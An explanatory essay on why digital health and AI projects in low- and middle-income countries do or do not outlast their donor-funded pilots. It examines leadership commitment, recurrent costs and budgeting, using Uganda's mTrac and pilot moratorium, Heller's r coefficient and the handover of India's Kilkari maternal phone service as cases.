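# Leadership Commitment and Running Costs: Why Health AI Projects Do or Do Not Outlast Their Pilots

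## Pilots, scale-up and the meaning of commitment

Digital health is the use of phones, computers and software in health care. In low- and middle-income countries it includes text messages that remind patients of appointments, electronic clinic registers, national databases of disease reports and, more recently, AI systems that help health workers recognise illness. *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* (Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2018) describes the years from about 2005 to 2010 as a time of small demonstrations, often meant only to show that an idea could work, with little thought for what a whole country would need. Donors (foreign governments, foundations and international funds) paid for many of these projects, and many stopped when the grant ended (Mobile Monday, *UNICEF and Text to Change*, 2010).

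AI projects now start in much the same way. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes an AI-assisted system for tracking fevers in four Ugandan districts. The system agreed closely with the judgments of the Village Health Teams, Uganda's volunteer community health workers. That is a good result for a trial, but it leaves open who will run and fund the system in five years.

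### One clinic, three tablets

Suppose the midwives at a rural health centre record antenatal visits in a paper book. A foundation gives a university a two-year grant to replace the book with an app on three tablets, in this health centre and nine others. This is a *pilot*, a time-limited trial of a system at a few sites, usually funded by a grant. If the health ministry later extends the app to the region or the country, that is *scale-up*. The app has *survived* if the midwives still use it routinely after the original project funding has ended.

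Buying the tablets, writing the software and training the first midwives are *capital costs*, which are paid once. *Recurrent costs*, or running costs, come back every year for as long as anyone uses the system. They include mobile data, repairs, replacement tablets, a server, training for midwives who join later, and phone support for when the app freezes. For an AI system, they also include checking and updating the model. The grant pays for both kinds of cost during the trial, which is partly why recurrent costs are so easy to overlook.

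Champions and sponsors are often confused. A midwife who likes the app and teaches it to her colleagues is a *champion*, someone who promotes a system out of conviction, with or without formal authority. A district health officer who can order every health centre to use it, and can ask for money in next year's budget, is a *sponsor*. The same person can be both, but a champion without authority can at best keep the app going in her own clinic.

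mTrac is a Ugandan reporting system, involving no AI, in which health workers use their own phones to text in weekly counts of diseases and medicine stocks. *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) puts the initial investment at about US$4.5 million, mainly from international donors, for software, computers, modems, training and policy work. The ministry then took on some of the recurrent costs, mostly internet connections and software maintenance, but not the text messages. By that point mTrac covered every district in Uganda, which shows that a system can finish its scale-up and still rely on outsiders for something it cannot run without.

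### What counts as commitment

Ministers attend the launch of nearly every project. When Uganda's health ministry presented "Vision 2012", a framework for a national health information system, over 100 people attended, including the ministers of health and of communication technology, according to Capacity Project's *Uganda Ministry of Health Launches National E-Health System*. In May 2023 Diana Atwine, the ministry's Permanent Secretary (its most senior civil servant), launched a new digital health plan and promised that going digital would "bring efficiency", as quoted in UG Mirror's *MOH PS Dr. Atwine Launches Health Info & Digital Health Strategic Plan* (2023).

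There is no reason to think the speakers were insincere. The trouble is that a speech costs very little, and officials can give much the same one for a system they will fund and for a system they will have forgotten in a year. Someone in the audience learns almost nothing about which of the two it is. Support in words only is *endorsement*. *Commitment* is support that shows in acts that cost something, and an outsider can look for the acts:

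- A named owner, meaning an office or official who has to answer for the system when it breaks. This is cheap, but it is more than many pilots get.
- A signed agreement on who runs the system, who pays and from what date. Its worth depends on whether it contains amounts.
- Staff posts. The people promoting Uganda's electronic reporting systems persuaded the ministry to turn an existing unit into a Division of Health Information, which was to have its own skilled staff, as Huang and colleagues recount. Salaries are hard to take back.
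- A budget line, which is a named item in the approved budget of a government or insurer.
- Money released. A treasury can approve a sum and then not pay it out, so this is the sign that is hardest to fake.

A *handover*, the transfer of a system's operation and cost to a long-term owner such as a government, can fall anywhere on this scale. In 2026 Uganda's ministry received 16 digital platforms from Makerere University, including electronic medical records, outbreak tracking and stock monitoring for essential medicines. The package included trained staff and upgraded hospital networks, according to Kampala Post's *Ministry of Health Takes Over National Digital Health Systems from Makerere University* (2026), and the university's dean called the systems "fully owned by the government". Musoke (2026), in *U.S-backed health systems transition to Ugandan control in major digital shift*, traces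 them to a 15-year programme with US support. Uganda's government is now also responsible for the running costs, but whether it pays them will only become clear from its accounts over the next few years.

### "Pilotitis" and Uganda's halt

People in the field use the word "pilotitis" for trials that multiply but never grow. It is unclear who coined the term, but it was in use by November 2010, when Camfield (2010), in *My top take-aways from #mHS10, the mHealth Summit 2010*, complained about a "seemingly endless march" of new pilots in mHealth (health care by mobile phone) and noted that Christopher Bailey of the World Health Organization had finally called out the problem on stage. Two years later Chamberlain, in *Pilot-itis*, described it as an inability to move beyond the pilot stage. She partly blamed donors, who mostly funded short trials with small grants.

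Uganda became the standard example, with more than 50 pilots according to the World Bank's *ICTs to transform health in Africa*. David McCann, writing from inside UNICEF's Kampala office in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* (2012), described one team tracking medicine shortages in Moroto on 50 Samsung phones and another that had done something similar in Gulu on BlackBerries. The two teams probably could not share their data.

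In January 2012 a Ministry of Health directive (ADM 45/273/01) halted new eHealth projects, subject to administrative approval, until the ministry had policy guidelines in place, according to James Zere of the Ugandan health-rights organisation CEHURD. The ministry wanted future projects to exchange data with other systems, be sustainable and follow its existing data rules. *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* lists an agreed national policy among the main conditions for lifting the halt. Some later accounts describe a broader halt. *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa and Low-Resource Settings*, for example, reports that Uganda halted all mobile health initiatives. Zere's narrower account fits better with the expansion of mTrac while the halt was in force.

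One reader objected, replying to McCann with a story from another East African country, where the central ministry had made a remote district replace an information system that worked well with an unfinished national one that the staff did not trust. A sponsor with the authority to order adoption can also use it to shut down something useful.

An often-cited statistic is that about 23 of 36 Ugandan mHealth projects never got past the pilot phase. It owes much of its fame to *Scaling Up mHealth* (Tomlinson, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 2013), which appears to have taken it from *Scaling up mobile health*, a 2011 report by J. Lemaire for the organisation Advanced Development for Africa. The figure is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. It covers projects from 2008 and 2009, so some had only had two or three years to grow when the report came out. It also implies that about 13 of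 the 36 did move on, which is not a terrible record for experiments. Nor does it show whether the other projects lacked a sponsor, lacked money or were simply not very good. The World Bank's figure of "more than 50" counts pilots that existed, not pilots that failed.

What did the halt achieve? mTrac is the best case for it. The system began as a pilot in two districts in 2009 and 2010, and the ministry made it one of a handful of projects with permission to scale up. It reached about 1,000 facilities in 28 districts by March 2012, government facilities in all 112 districts a year later, and roughly 4,400 facilities by June 2015. Over 18 months, the share of facilities that had run out of the main malaria medicines fell from 25% to 14%. (One of the three authors reporting this worked for UNICEF, which built the underlying software, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.)

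The field as a whole has a weaker record. Kiberu, Mars and Scott (2017), in *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda*, searched the literature in 2015 and concluded from 48 documents that most projects were donor-funded, isolated from one another and not sustained, although many of those documents describe work from before the halt. By 2023 the ministry was again calling for an end to scattered pilots, and ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) noted that this was not its first moratorium. In June 2026 the ministry itself launched a system for tracking maternal and newborn deaths that was still a pilot in three districts, according to allAfrica's *Health Ministry Launches Real-Time Digital System to Track Maternal, Newborn Deaths* (2026). Running a pilot is not a fault in itself. Forbidding uncoordinated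 projects costs a ministry fairly little, but it does not provide the money to run the good ones.

### Sponsor and money together

If a sponsor and running costs are what decide survival, each combination of the two should lead to a different outcome.

| | Recurrent costs funded | Recurrent costs not funded |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed sponsor** | Routine use continues after the grant ends. | Use fades as devices break and data plans lapse, unless the sponsor finds another donor. |
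| **No committed sponsor** | The system runs alongside the health service for as long as the outside payer stays, then stops abruptly. | The system stops with the grant, or within months of it. |

Ghana's telemedicine service, which lets community health workers consult by phone, appears to have had both a sponsor and funding. *Best practices in scaling digital health in low and middle income countries* (Labrique, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2018) reports that a public-private partnership paid for the pilot and the Ghana Health Service later took over the operating and maintenance costs. Projects are often only partly funded, which makes them harder to classify. mTrac, for example, had a sponsor but only part of its running costs covered.

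Committed leadership and funding for running costs also tend to occur together, because a sponsor with authority is the person most able to get money. The most informative cases are therefore systems with only one of the two, such as a determined sponsor but no budget, or ample funding but nobody in the ministry who takes responsibility. These cases give some idea of which condition keeps a project going.

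The theory can be tested if we judge commitment by posts, budget lines and payments that were on record before anyone knew how the project would end. If we instead infer from a project's death that its sponsor was not truly committed, the theory can never be wrong. It would count against the theory if many systems with a committed sponsor and secure funding died anyway, or if many systems with neither survived.

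### Other reasons a project might die

A pilot may also end because the tool was not useful. In 2013, Tomlinson and colleagues knew of no mHealth intervention that met their standard for national use, which included two good trials under controlled conditions, two more under ordinary ones, and information on costs. The evidence for AI has a similar gap. In Africa it consists mainly of accuracy studies, according to the review *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, and a model can be accurate without making any patient healthier. When a project closes because few people used it, the cause can also be mistaken for a lack of funding. *Strengthening scaling up through learning from implementation* describes a Bangladeshi scheme that linked village doctors to a call centre, where the company running the centre had so few clients that it earned too little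 to carry on. The grid would count this as unfunded running costs, although the shortfall came from low use.

Clinicians may also reject a system, openly or quietly. Huang and colleagues distinguish *adoption*, which staff can hardly refuse when the government orders it, from *acceptance*, when the system has become an ordinary part of the day. A sponsor can order staff to adopt a system but cannot make them accept it. *Uganda Moves to Connect Antenatal Care, Birth and Death Records* (Musoke, 2026) describes Joan Namugenyi, a midwife in Uganda's Mukono District who was not at all comfortable with the technology when she started using an electronic antenatal register in July 2024.

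Unreliable electricity is another obstacle. Gucwaki (2026), in *Kiryandongo health facilities struggle with EMR system*, found that health workers in Kiryandongo, another Ugandan district, see the point of electronic records but struggle with weak networks, unstable power and too few computers. The head of one health centre told him that patients stuck in the queue abuse the staff because they believe the staff are delaying care on purpose. Some of this is the running-cost problem again, since a yearly budget could buy more computers, but the power grid is beyond any single project's budget.

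Finally, a system may not connect to the others in a facility, so staff have to enter the same data twice. This was a serious problem with China's national disease-reporting system, set up after the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Doctors had to enter the same details in the national system and their hospital's own, remote clinics had poor connections, and staff complained of long hours of data entry. Even so, the system survived, and by the end of 2010 it was running in 68,000 facilities. The government had spent about US$100 million on it, and the law required hospitals to report. Authority and money can apparently sustain a system despite considerable staff frustration, at least where the state has a lot of both.

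Timing helps tell these explanations apart. Money is not the reason if midwives stop opening the app while the grant is still paying for everything, but it probably is if they use the app daily until the month the data plan lapses.

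## How a project enters a government budget, and why running costs are missed

Suppose the midwives in the ten health centres have come to like the antenatal app, and the district health officer wants to keep it when the foundation's two-year grant ends. The officer can order everyone to keep using it, but the money for mobile data has to come from a public budget, and getting it into that budget can easily take a year or more. The details vary between countries, and state governments and national insurers have their own rules, but the steps are roughly the same in most places.

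### From a pilot to the first public payment

First, a sponsor has to adopt the project by writing it into the health ministry's plan for the coming year and assigning an office to run it. Projects can stall at this stage if everyone in the ministry still thinks of the app as the university's. Participants in an April 2026 discussion in Oxford, co-hosted by Transform Health (2026), a coalition that campaigns for digital health, named unclear ownership as one of the main barriers to adoption at scale.

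The sponsor's office then writes a costed request for what the app will need next year, but the ministry may not have the figures. In Devex's *What will it take to bring digital health solutions to scale?*, Derek Treatman of the consulting firm Vital Wave explains that organisations competing for projects often hide their costs, including salaries, so a government can take over a programme without knowing what it costs to run. A sponsor can ask for full accounts while the grant is running and the project team still has a reason to help. Even full accounts need adjusting, because development organisations often pay much more than governments do. A request based on the project's salaries will look too expensive, but one based on government salaries may be too low to hire anyone who can maintain the software.

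The finance ministry then sets a *ceiling*, the most that the health ministry can spend that year. It depends mainly on expected revenue and debt payments, and much less on what the ministries want. Under a ceiling, spending on the app leaves less for medicines, fuel or salaries, and a new item with no history is easy to drop. Vota (2025), in *Why Your Digital Health Pilots Never Scale*, therefore advises designing a project to fit existing budget lines. The advice draws on a webinar by Wysa, which makes a mental health chatbot and wants Indian states as customers, but it makes sense as a way to get into the budget. However, an app funded from a general "supplies" line has no protection if someone needs the money for something else. A sponsor might reasonably start inside an existing line and ask for a separate one a year or two later.

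Parliament, or the insurer's board, then approves the budget, rarely discussing anything as small as an app. A late round of cuts to make the totals fit is a bigger danger, and the sponsor can only make sure that whoever makes the cuts knows what the item is for.

After a budget is approved, the treasury releases the money during the year as revenue comes in. Mills and Gilson's 1988 textbook *Health Economics for Developing Countries* describes frequent gaps between the amount budgeted and the amount that arrives. The book lists these gaps among several reasons why tax revenue is an unreliable source of money for health. Another is that government finances are unstable in countries that depend heavily on import and export taxes. When money is short, governments cut operations and maintenance first, according to *Public Investment, Public Finance, and Growth* (Adam and Bevan, 2014). A month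 of data is easier to cut than a tablet the government has already bought. A sponsor can therefore try to get the year's data and hosting paid for in the first quarter.

Finally, the ministry usually has to put the work out to tender, inviting companies to bid. In some countries this starts before the treasury releases the money. The university that built the app may not be allowed to bid, or may lose to a cheaper firm that has never seen the code. If the university also owns the software, the winner may have to rebuild the app from scratch. It is best to settle ownership when the foundation signs the grant, long before the tender. Tender rules mattered a great deal for Kilkari, an Indian phone service for mothers.

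A sponsor can do all of this well and still lose the project because the grant ends before government funding begins. If the grant ends in December and the government's financial year starts in July, nobody pays for the project from January to June, even if the budget request is approved. If the sponsor misses that budget and has to wait for the next one, the gap grows to eighteen months, by which time the midwives will have gone back to the paper book. A small extension of the grant would cover the shorter gap, provided someone asks for it early enough.

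### When the sponsor leaves office

The budget process is long enough that a minister or senior official sponsoring a project may leave partway through. If a sponsor had a one-in-three chance of leaving in any given year (an invented figure), a project that depended on that person would have about a 54% chance of still having them after eighteen months, and about a 30% chance after three years.

The effect of a sponsor's departure depends on how far the project has got. If the sponsor leaves before the budget is final, the successor may inherit only a plan and some verbal promises. Once there is a budget line, the successor would have to choose to remove it, and somebody might object. A signed contract is even harder to drop, at least until it expires.

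The successor may also have little reason to care. The IMF (International Monetary Fund), in its 2006 handbook on scaling up aid to Africa, lists the belief that new projects bring political advantage among the reasons why governments neglect running costs. A new minister gets little credit for renewing the data plan on a predecessor's app, and quite a lot for launching a different one. (It can go the other way too, when a new official revives something the last one had blocked.)

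At the Oxford discussion, Julius Mbeya of the Lwala Community Alliance, a Kenyan health organisation, said that spending on a programme can shrink but cannot go to zero, and that specific budget lines are critical. Transform Health also favours laws that outlast a government and technical teams that stay when ministers change. These are the opinions of people who run and promote such programmes, and nobody at the discussion counted how many projects had survived a change of minister with or without these protections. Still, the protections could plausibly work. Uganda's Division of Health Information, for example, has its own skilled staff, who could keep a system running when the minister changes.

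### Why the yearly cost goes missing

The underfunding of running costs is much older than digital health. Peter Heller, an economist at the IMF, worked on the problem through the 1970s, mostly with roads, schools and clinics in mind. In *The underfinancing of recurrent development costs*, Heller (1979) argued that governments across the developing world were failing to operate and maintain what they had already built. In *On the care and feeding of a gift horse*, Over (1983) counts five explanations in Heller's article. Two concern mistaken rules for running existing projects. A third is that donors and governments were slow to notice how much the newly popular social projects cost to run. The other two are that governments had to pay for more basic state functions first, and that some were unwilling to raise enough tax.

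Donors made the problem worse by preferring to pay for capital, partly because of incentives inside the aid agencies. Judith Tendler, who had worked as an economist for the US Agency for International Development, observed that an official's career there depended on disbursing money, and that a large project takes less staff time per dollar than a small one. Over, who quotes this account, adds that agencies tended to pay only for the part of a project that needed foreign currency. For the antenatal app, that would mean the imported tablets and perhaps the software licence, but not the local technician. Rules have loosened since the 1970s, and by 2006 the IMF handbook described the preference for capital as a thing of the past, but it still helps explain how the habit began.

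Many governments also plan the two kinds of spending separately. A *development budget* contains investment projects and often includes donors' money, while a *recurrent budget* contains salaries, medicines and other costs of keeping services open. In some countries a planning ministry prepares the first and the finance ministry the second. The app enters the development budget as a two-year project. After two years it drops out, and it does not appear in the recurrent budget because the people who prepare that budget do not know about it. Adam and Bevan say that splitting responsibility for investment and upkeep often makes the underfunding worse. The labels can also be misleading, since a "development" project may include phone bills and drivers' wages that recur every year.

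There are better ways to budget for running costs. *Recurrent expenditure requirements of capital projects*, a 2002 World Bank paper by Hood, Husband and Yu, gives guidance on how to include future running costs when a ministry asks for capital. PEFA, an international programme that scores how well governments manage public money, gives its top mark for project costing (*Dimension 11.3. Investment project costing*) only to governments that project the full life-cycle cost of major investments, both capital and recurrent, year by year. An app for ten clinics is unlikely to count as a major investment, so even a government with the top mark could miss its running costs.

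The grant also hides the running costs. As long as the foundation pays for the data, hosting and repairs, the ministry receives no bill and the app looks free to its users. The official deciding whether to adopt it has never had to pay for it. The IMF handbook says maintenance is also neglected because the harm from skipping it isn't immediate. A server without security updates, for example, will probably run well for months.

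### Heller's r coefficient

Heller's most useful tool was a simple ratio, the *r coefficient*:

r = recurrent cost per year ÷ capital cost

In a hypothetical example, the antenatal app costs $400,000 to set up, including software, tablets and the first round of training, and r is 0.25. It therefore costs $100,000 a year to run, or $500,000 over five years, which is more than the set-up cost. Total running costs equal the capital cost after 1/r years, which is four years in this case.

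If the midwives use the app throughout the two-year grant, the grant pays $400,000 for set-up and $200,000 for running costs. Running costs are only a third of that $600,000, so the app looks like a mostly one-time expense, but over five years they make up 56% of the total. If building the software takes the whole first year, the grant covers just one year of running costs, a fifth of what five years of use will need.

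Heller's estimates of r ranged from 1% to 72%, according to Adam and Bevan. They were low for economic infrastructure such as roads and higher for social infrastructure such as clinics. A clinic needs nurses and drugs every day, whereas a road needs little daily spending.

Later figures for health were far lower. Hood and colleagues averaged costs across World Bank and Asian Development Bank projects and found yearly recurrent costs of up to 7% of the investment in health, against 33% in education, according to the IMF handbook. They also found that costs varied enormously between similar projects. One cause is that upgrading an existing clinic adds little to the yearly bill, because the government was already paying the nurses.

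This matters for digital projects, most of which also go into clinics that already exist. The midwife's salary should not count towards the app's r, since the ministry would pay it anyway. But phones and software need more upkeep than buildings. Adam and Bevan cite estimates that minimum yearly maintenance is 2% of capital for roads and 8% for telephone networks, excluding the cost of operating the network. mTrac, Uganda's text-message reporting system, took an initial investment of US$4.5 million. A system of that size would cost $315,000 a year to run at 7% of capital, and over $1.1 million at 25%. A ministry that borrows an average from another kind of project could be wrong by a factor of three or more, so it needs an itemised estimate of its own.

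Adam and Bevan also modelled the effect of government underspending on upkeep in a low-income economy. In their main set-up, proper maintenance costs 2.5 cents a year for each dollar of installed public capital. The capital loses 5% of its value a year with that maintenance and 10% with none, so skipping 2.5 cents of maintenance destroys an extra 5 cents of capital. If the government provides only half the operating money needed, it gets half the service, but the service recovers once funding is restored.

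They know of no measurements that support these assumptions, but consider them conservative because a clinic with enough staff but too few medicines probably loses more than a proportional share of its services. An app may be an extreme case, because a tablet with no data plan cannot send any records, even if the server is running well.

Neglected maintenance often leads to a new capital project later. Adam and Bevan mention the World Bank's many loans to "rehabilitate" roads and other infrastructure. Similarly, a ministry might be unable to find $100,000 a year for an old app but able to find a donor with $400,000 for a new one. This may be one reason pilots multiply.

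### Could it be right to let a project die?

Over argued that governments are often acting sensibly, rather than making a mistake, when they give a project less money for running costs than its design calls for.

Luck alone doesn't explain why governments underspend on running costs. A rise in fuel prices can upset a sensible plan, but some surprises should be pleasant, so luck alone would lead governments to overspend about as often as they underspend. Heller and other observers saw far more underspending.

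Over's explanation is that the projects were too ambitious from the start. In the model, the donor first supplies the capital. The government then decides how much to add each year for running costs, knowing what else it could buy with the money. The donor cares about this project's output, while the government cares about everything it has to provide. Both gain from agreeing on a bigger design than the government would have chosen on its own with the same capital, but once the equipment is in place, the government does best by underfunding its running costs. Over compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each follow their own interest and end up with a worse result for both.

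Over notes that donors make governments sign agreements to supply the running costs, and takes this as evidence that the two sides want different things, since the agreements would otherwise be unnecessary. This is suggestive, but the paper is theoretical and does not test its model on actual projects.

In the model, more capital from the donor can also lead the government to spend more without any policing. This happens when equipment is a poor substitute for running money, or when the government's demand for the output is very elastic, meaning that it wants a lot more as the output gets cheaper. Tablets are a very poor substitute for data plans, so a ministry that really wants the antenatal records should be willing to pay more as the system grows, and if it pays nothing, it may never have wanted them very much.

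This complicates the idea that sponsors and running costs determine which projects survive. If a ministry lets the app end and spends the $100,000 on drugs to stop bleeding after childbirth, that may well be better for mothers. The paperwork can help show what happened. A ministry that received a costed request and turned it down made a choice, good or bad. If nobody wrote the request, the project was lost in the gap between the two budgets. Some losses fit neither description, such as those after the abrupt US aid cuts of 2025, when governments had little time to plan.

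### What AI adds to the yearly bill

Any digital system needs hosting, support and training. AI systems need more of each, plus some work that ordinary software does not require.

| Yearly cost | Ordinary software | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or use charges | Often a flat fee, or nothing for open-source software | Often a charge per scan, message or patient |
| Hosting | A server for the records | More computing power, or fees to a company that runs the model |
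| Local validation | A check that a new version works | A test of each new version on local patients whose diagnosis is known |
| Monitoring | A check that the system is running | Regular checks that its answers are still accurate |
| Staff retraining | Lessons for new staff | Also lessons on when to overrule the model, repeated when it changes |
| Support | Help with passwords and broken devices | Also someone to investigate wrong or dangerous answers |

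Lorn, Chhon and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare in Cambodia*, name several of these among the conditions for using AI in Cambodia's health service, including local validation, skilled staff for monitoring and long-term financing. Cambodia launched a new electronic reporting system across all 25 provinces in May 2026, but they warn that this does not mean the country is ready for AI. Their article is a perspective and does not estimate costs. Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund, a large international donor for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, writes in *From Pilots to Scale* that digital infrastructure "requires maintenance" and that AI needs sustainable financing, but he gives no figures either.

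Charges per use make the r coefficient less useful for planning, because the yearly bill grows with use while the capital cost stays the same. Suppose the antenatal app gains an AI adviser, and $40,000 of the $100,000 yearly cost now pays for 200,000 consultations at 20 cents each. If midwives like it and use triples, the charges rise to $120,000 and the total to $180,000, which raises r from 0.25 to 0.45. A more popular tool is therefore more likely to exceed the ceiling. A flat fee avoids this, but the ministry then pays the same amount even if hardly anyone uses the tool. Tuberculosis programmes that buy software to read chest X-rays face a similar choice.

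The model must be validated again whenever it changes, and if a company hosts it, the company may decide when that happens. The patients can change too. Lorn and colleagues note that an algorithm may perform differently in another population, or where a disease is more or less common. For example, a screening model might flag 90% of sick people and correctly clear 90% of healthy ones. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of those flagged are sick. In a district where only 2% have it, about 16% of those flagged are sick, and staff send more than five healthy people for further tests for every sick one. Although the software is the same, the district has to budget for more follow-up tests for each case it finds.

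Checking accuracy also costs money. To find out whether the model still catches 90% of sick people, staff need patients confirmed to have the disease. With 100 of them, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Where 2% of patients are sick, finding 100 means giving a reliable test to about 5,000 people. At an invented price of $10 a test, that is $50,000, or half the app's original yearly running cost. Testing everyone the model flags and only a sample of the rest would be cheaper, but the sample cannot be too small, because all the sick patients the model misses are in that second group.

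A ministry looking for savings will find this an easy cost to cut. Midwives complain the day the data plan lapses, but a model that gets worse still gives an answer every time, so staff in the clinic may not notice for a long time.

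## Kilkari in India: a phone service handed over to government

Kilkari is a free Indian phone service that calls pregnant women and new mothers once a week with recorded health advice. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, started it in the state of Bihar with a foundation grant. India's health ministry took it over in April 2019, and it ran for at least seven more years, a long time for a service that began as a donor-funded pilot.

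The main account of how this happened, *Ten lessons learnt* by Chamberlain, Dutt and colleagues (2021), comes from people who worked on the programme. Most worked for BBC Media Action and none for the ministry. They are frank about their own failed plans, but they can only report the ministry's reasons second-hand.

### Three services for basic phones

*Using behavioural design and theories of change to integrate communication solutions* (Dutt, Godfrey and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than half the women in Bihar were illiterate and had little access to mass media, but many households had a phone. From 2011 the Gates Foundation paid BBC Media Action to work with the state government on maternal and child health. The team's services did not use AI. They were built around recorded audio, which works on the cheapest handset, and all used the voice of a fictional doctor called Dr Anita.

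- *Mobile Academy* is a training course for community health workers, who dial a number, listen to lessons and answer quiz questions.
- *Mobile Kunji* ("guide") is a deck of printed cards with matching recordings, for health workers to use while they talk to a family.
- *Kilkari* ("baby's gurgle") calls the family directly. There are 72 weekly messages of a little over a minute each, from the second trimester to the child's first birthday.

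### Asking families to pay

In 2012, with three and a half years of grant money left, the team tried to cover the services' costs through revenue-sharing deals with six mobile phone companies. Its research the year before had suggested that health workers would pay about $1.50 for the whole of Mobile Academy, at one cent a minute, but nothing for Mobile Kunji, although they used it every day. Fathers, rather than mothers, decided how much to spend on phones, and they would pay about 1.25 cents a week for Kilkari. They could not pay for all eighteen months in advance, because that would have cost about $1, as much as they spent on calls in a month.

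The phone companies kept 80% to 90% of the revenue. Kilkari's actual price was one cent a week, so a family that stayed for eighteen months paid about 78 cents, and the project received between 8 and 16 cents of it. The project had to cover the cost of finding the family out of that share. Advertising by phone and in top-up shops mainly reached young men, who were either unmarried or saw no point in paying for this kind of advice. Reaching pregnant women in villages meant sending people there, which cost more than the few cents the project received per family.

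People did want the services. Almost 169,000 families subscribed to Kilkari, and 50,000 health workers paid for Mobile Academy themselves and finished it. Chamberlain and colleagues say that most projects first test their plans for long-term funding in the last months of a grant. If the team had discovered the shortfall that late, the services would probably have ended with the grant. Because the team had started early, it had time to look for another payer.

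Under the new plan, the government would pay for the calls and families would get them free. The government could also negotiate a lower price per call because it was buying in bulk from a single phone company. It took six months of steady work with the national health ministry just to agree on the scope of the expansion and get approval to start.

### Cutting the design to fit a public budget

The ministry had reservations about a proposal to call families twice a week instead of once. A second call would have doubled the call charges and required much more equipment, and it was already hard to get approval for the cost of one, so Kilkari kept to one call a week. Tests in Bihar had shown that people remembered a call best if it asked them to do one simple thing, but calls in the national version sometimes had to include several.

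Language was another compromise. When the team tested recordings in five Hindi-speaking states, rural women understood Hindi much less well than men, who spent more time in public places and heard more radio and television. Recording every local variety was unaffordable, so the writers settled on a plain Hindi that the largest number of women could follow. (The service later added other languages and had eleven by 2026.)

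In the eight pilot districts, Kilkari called women early in the morning, after lunch and in the early evening, the times they had said they preferred. A phone system needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, so calling women across the whole country in three short peaks would have required a lot of equipment that sat idle for most of the day. The national service instead spread its calls from 8:00 to 20:30, which was cheaper but meant that more calls came when women couldn't answer.

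The largest saving was in enrolment. Kilkari took phone numbers and due dates from the government's registers of pregnancies and births, which removed the marketing cost that had caused the user-paid model to fail. Clinic staff also did not have to sign women up, as they do for MomConnect, a similar service in South Africa. The ministry obtained an exemption from the telecom regulator's consent rules, so families received calls without asking for them, though they could unsubscribe at the end of each one. Some had never heard of Kilkari and mistook the calls for spam.

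The registers were of poor quality, however. Mohan, Bashingwa and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising the reach of mobile health messaging programmes*, tracked the 13.6 million records that reached Kilkari in 2018. The system rejected about 70% of them, mostly for invalid dates or duplicate phone numbers. The rest covered 21% of pregnancies in the 13 states, ranging from 77% in Delhi to 3% in Bihar, where the service had begun. More than a third of new subscribers joined after the birth and missed all the pregnancy advice. Of the subscribers who answered at least one early call, 39% stayed until the child's first birthday. These figures suggest that about 7 or 8 of every 100 pregnant women stayed with the full-length service to the end. An expensive enrolment drive would probably have kept a larger share of women, but the ministry would have had to pay for it every year.

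### Software the ministry could keep

Chamberlain and colleagues argue that open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change for free, can be harder to hand over to a government than software from a company, even though people who work in digital development often recommend it.

Their reasoning starts with maintenance. Software companies earn much of their income from yearly maintenance contracts, so they have a reason to keep support staff in the countries where they sell. Sometimes the only people who can maintain an open-source system are the ones who wrote it. Government purchasing rules may require at least three valid bids, so if only one firm knows the code, the ministry may be unable to hire it, even though the software is free.

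For Kilkari and Mobile Academy, the team made one-off payments for proprietary software licences with no end date or user limit. It also made sure it could transfer the licences to the government at no extra charge. Voice-system licences and the related professional services came to about $192,000 over the national programme, or 2% of its total cost.

This is good advice about licences, but I'd be wary of reading it as a case against open source.

 

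The number of firms that can maintain a program is what matters. Proprietary software with a single vendor can run into the same bidding rule, and a perpetual licence lets the ministry use the software but doesn't provide anyone to fix it. An open-source system that several local firms understand would avoid both problems. Chamberlain and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend checking the size of the user community, the documentation and the support available in the country. They give no figures comparing the cost of proprietary and open-source software.

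### Why Mobile Kunji stayed behind

Some 144,000 registered health workers used Mobile Kunji in Bihar over seven years, and two more states, Odisha and Uttar Pradesh, adopted it. Dutt and colleagues cite an independent review of evaluation data from Bihar that linked Mobile Kunji to longer conversations between health workers and families and to more trust in the health workers. Families who had seen it were also more likely to report exclusive breastfeeding, taking iron tablets and preparing for the birth. The health workers who used the cards may already have been more diligent, which could explain part of these associations.

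The national ministry left it out all the same. The ministry would have had to print and distribute cards to a million health workers and give each of them at least a day of in-person training, or at least a million working days in total. The recordings would have brought substantial call charges. There was also a belief that smartphone tools would soon make cards and recordings obsolete.

Kilkari and Mobile Academy needed little of this, because a small central team could run them nationwide. Mobile Kunji had government backing in three states, but nobody had found a version cheap and simple enough for a national budget. Dutt and colleagues add that the team had designed the services to reinforce one another, but that Kilkari went national without the face-to-face half of the original plan.

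### The handover and the yearly bill

In April 2019 BBC Media Action handed Kilkari and Mobile Academy to the ministry and to ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that works on maternal and child health. By then Kilkari had reached 10 million subscribers in 13 states, and 206,000 health workers had completed Mobile Academy. The ministry became responsible for the service, but ARMMAN did much of the work of running it.

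LeFevre, Mendiratta and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme*, put the cost of the national programme up to the handover at $8.4 million, of which 88% was recurrent. Calls were the largest item, at 23% of the total, followed by BBC Media Action's staff at 22%. In 2018, the last full year, the staff cost more than the calls.

Capital costs for the whole period were about $1.0 million, while running costs in 2018 alone were $2.1 million. The r coefficient, which is yearly running cost divided by capital cost, was therefore about 2.1. The highest value in Heller's estimates from the 1970s was 0.72. Kilkari's figure is somewhat inflated because the capital costs leave out the original development work in Bihar and the running costs include a charity's overheads. But if only the calls, technical support and the programme management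 unit are counted, the coefficient is still about 1.2.

Per person, though, the service was cheap, at about 54 cents for each of the 4.1 million subscribers who joined in 2018. That was still several times the 8 to 16 cents the project would have received from a paying family.

It is unclear how much of this the government was already paying before the handover. Chamberlain and colleagues write that the government covered all the call costs under the new model, but LeFevre and colleagues took their figures, including those for calls, from the accounts of the organisations running the programme.

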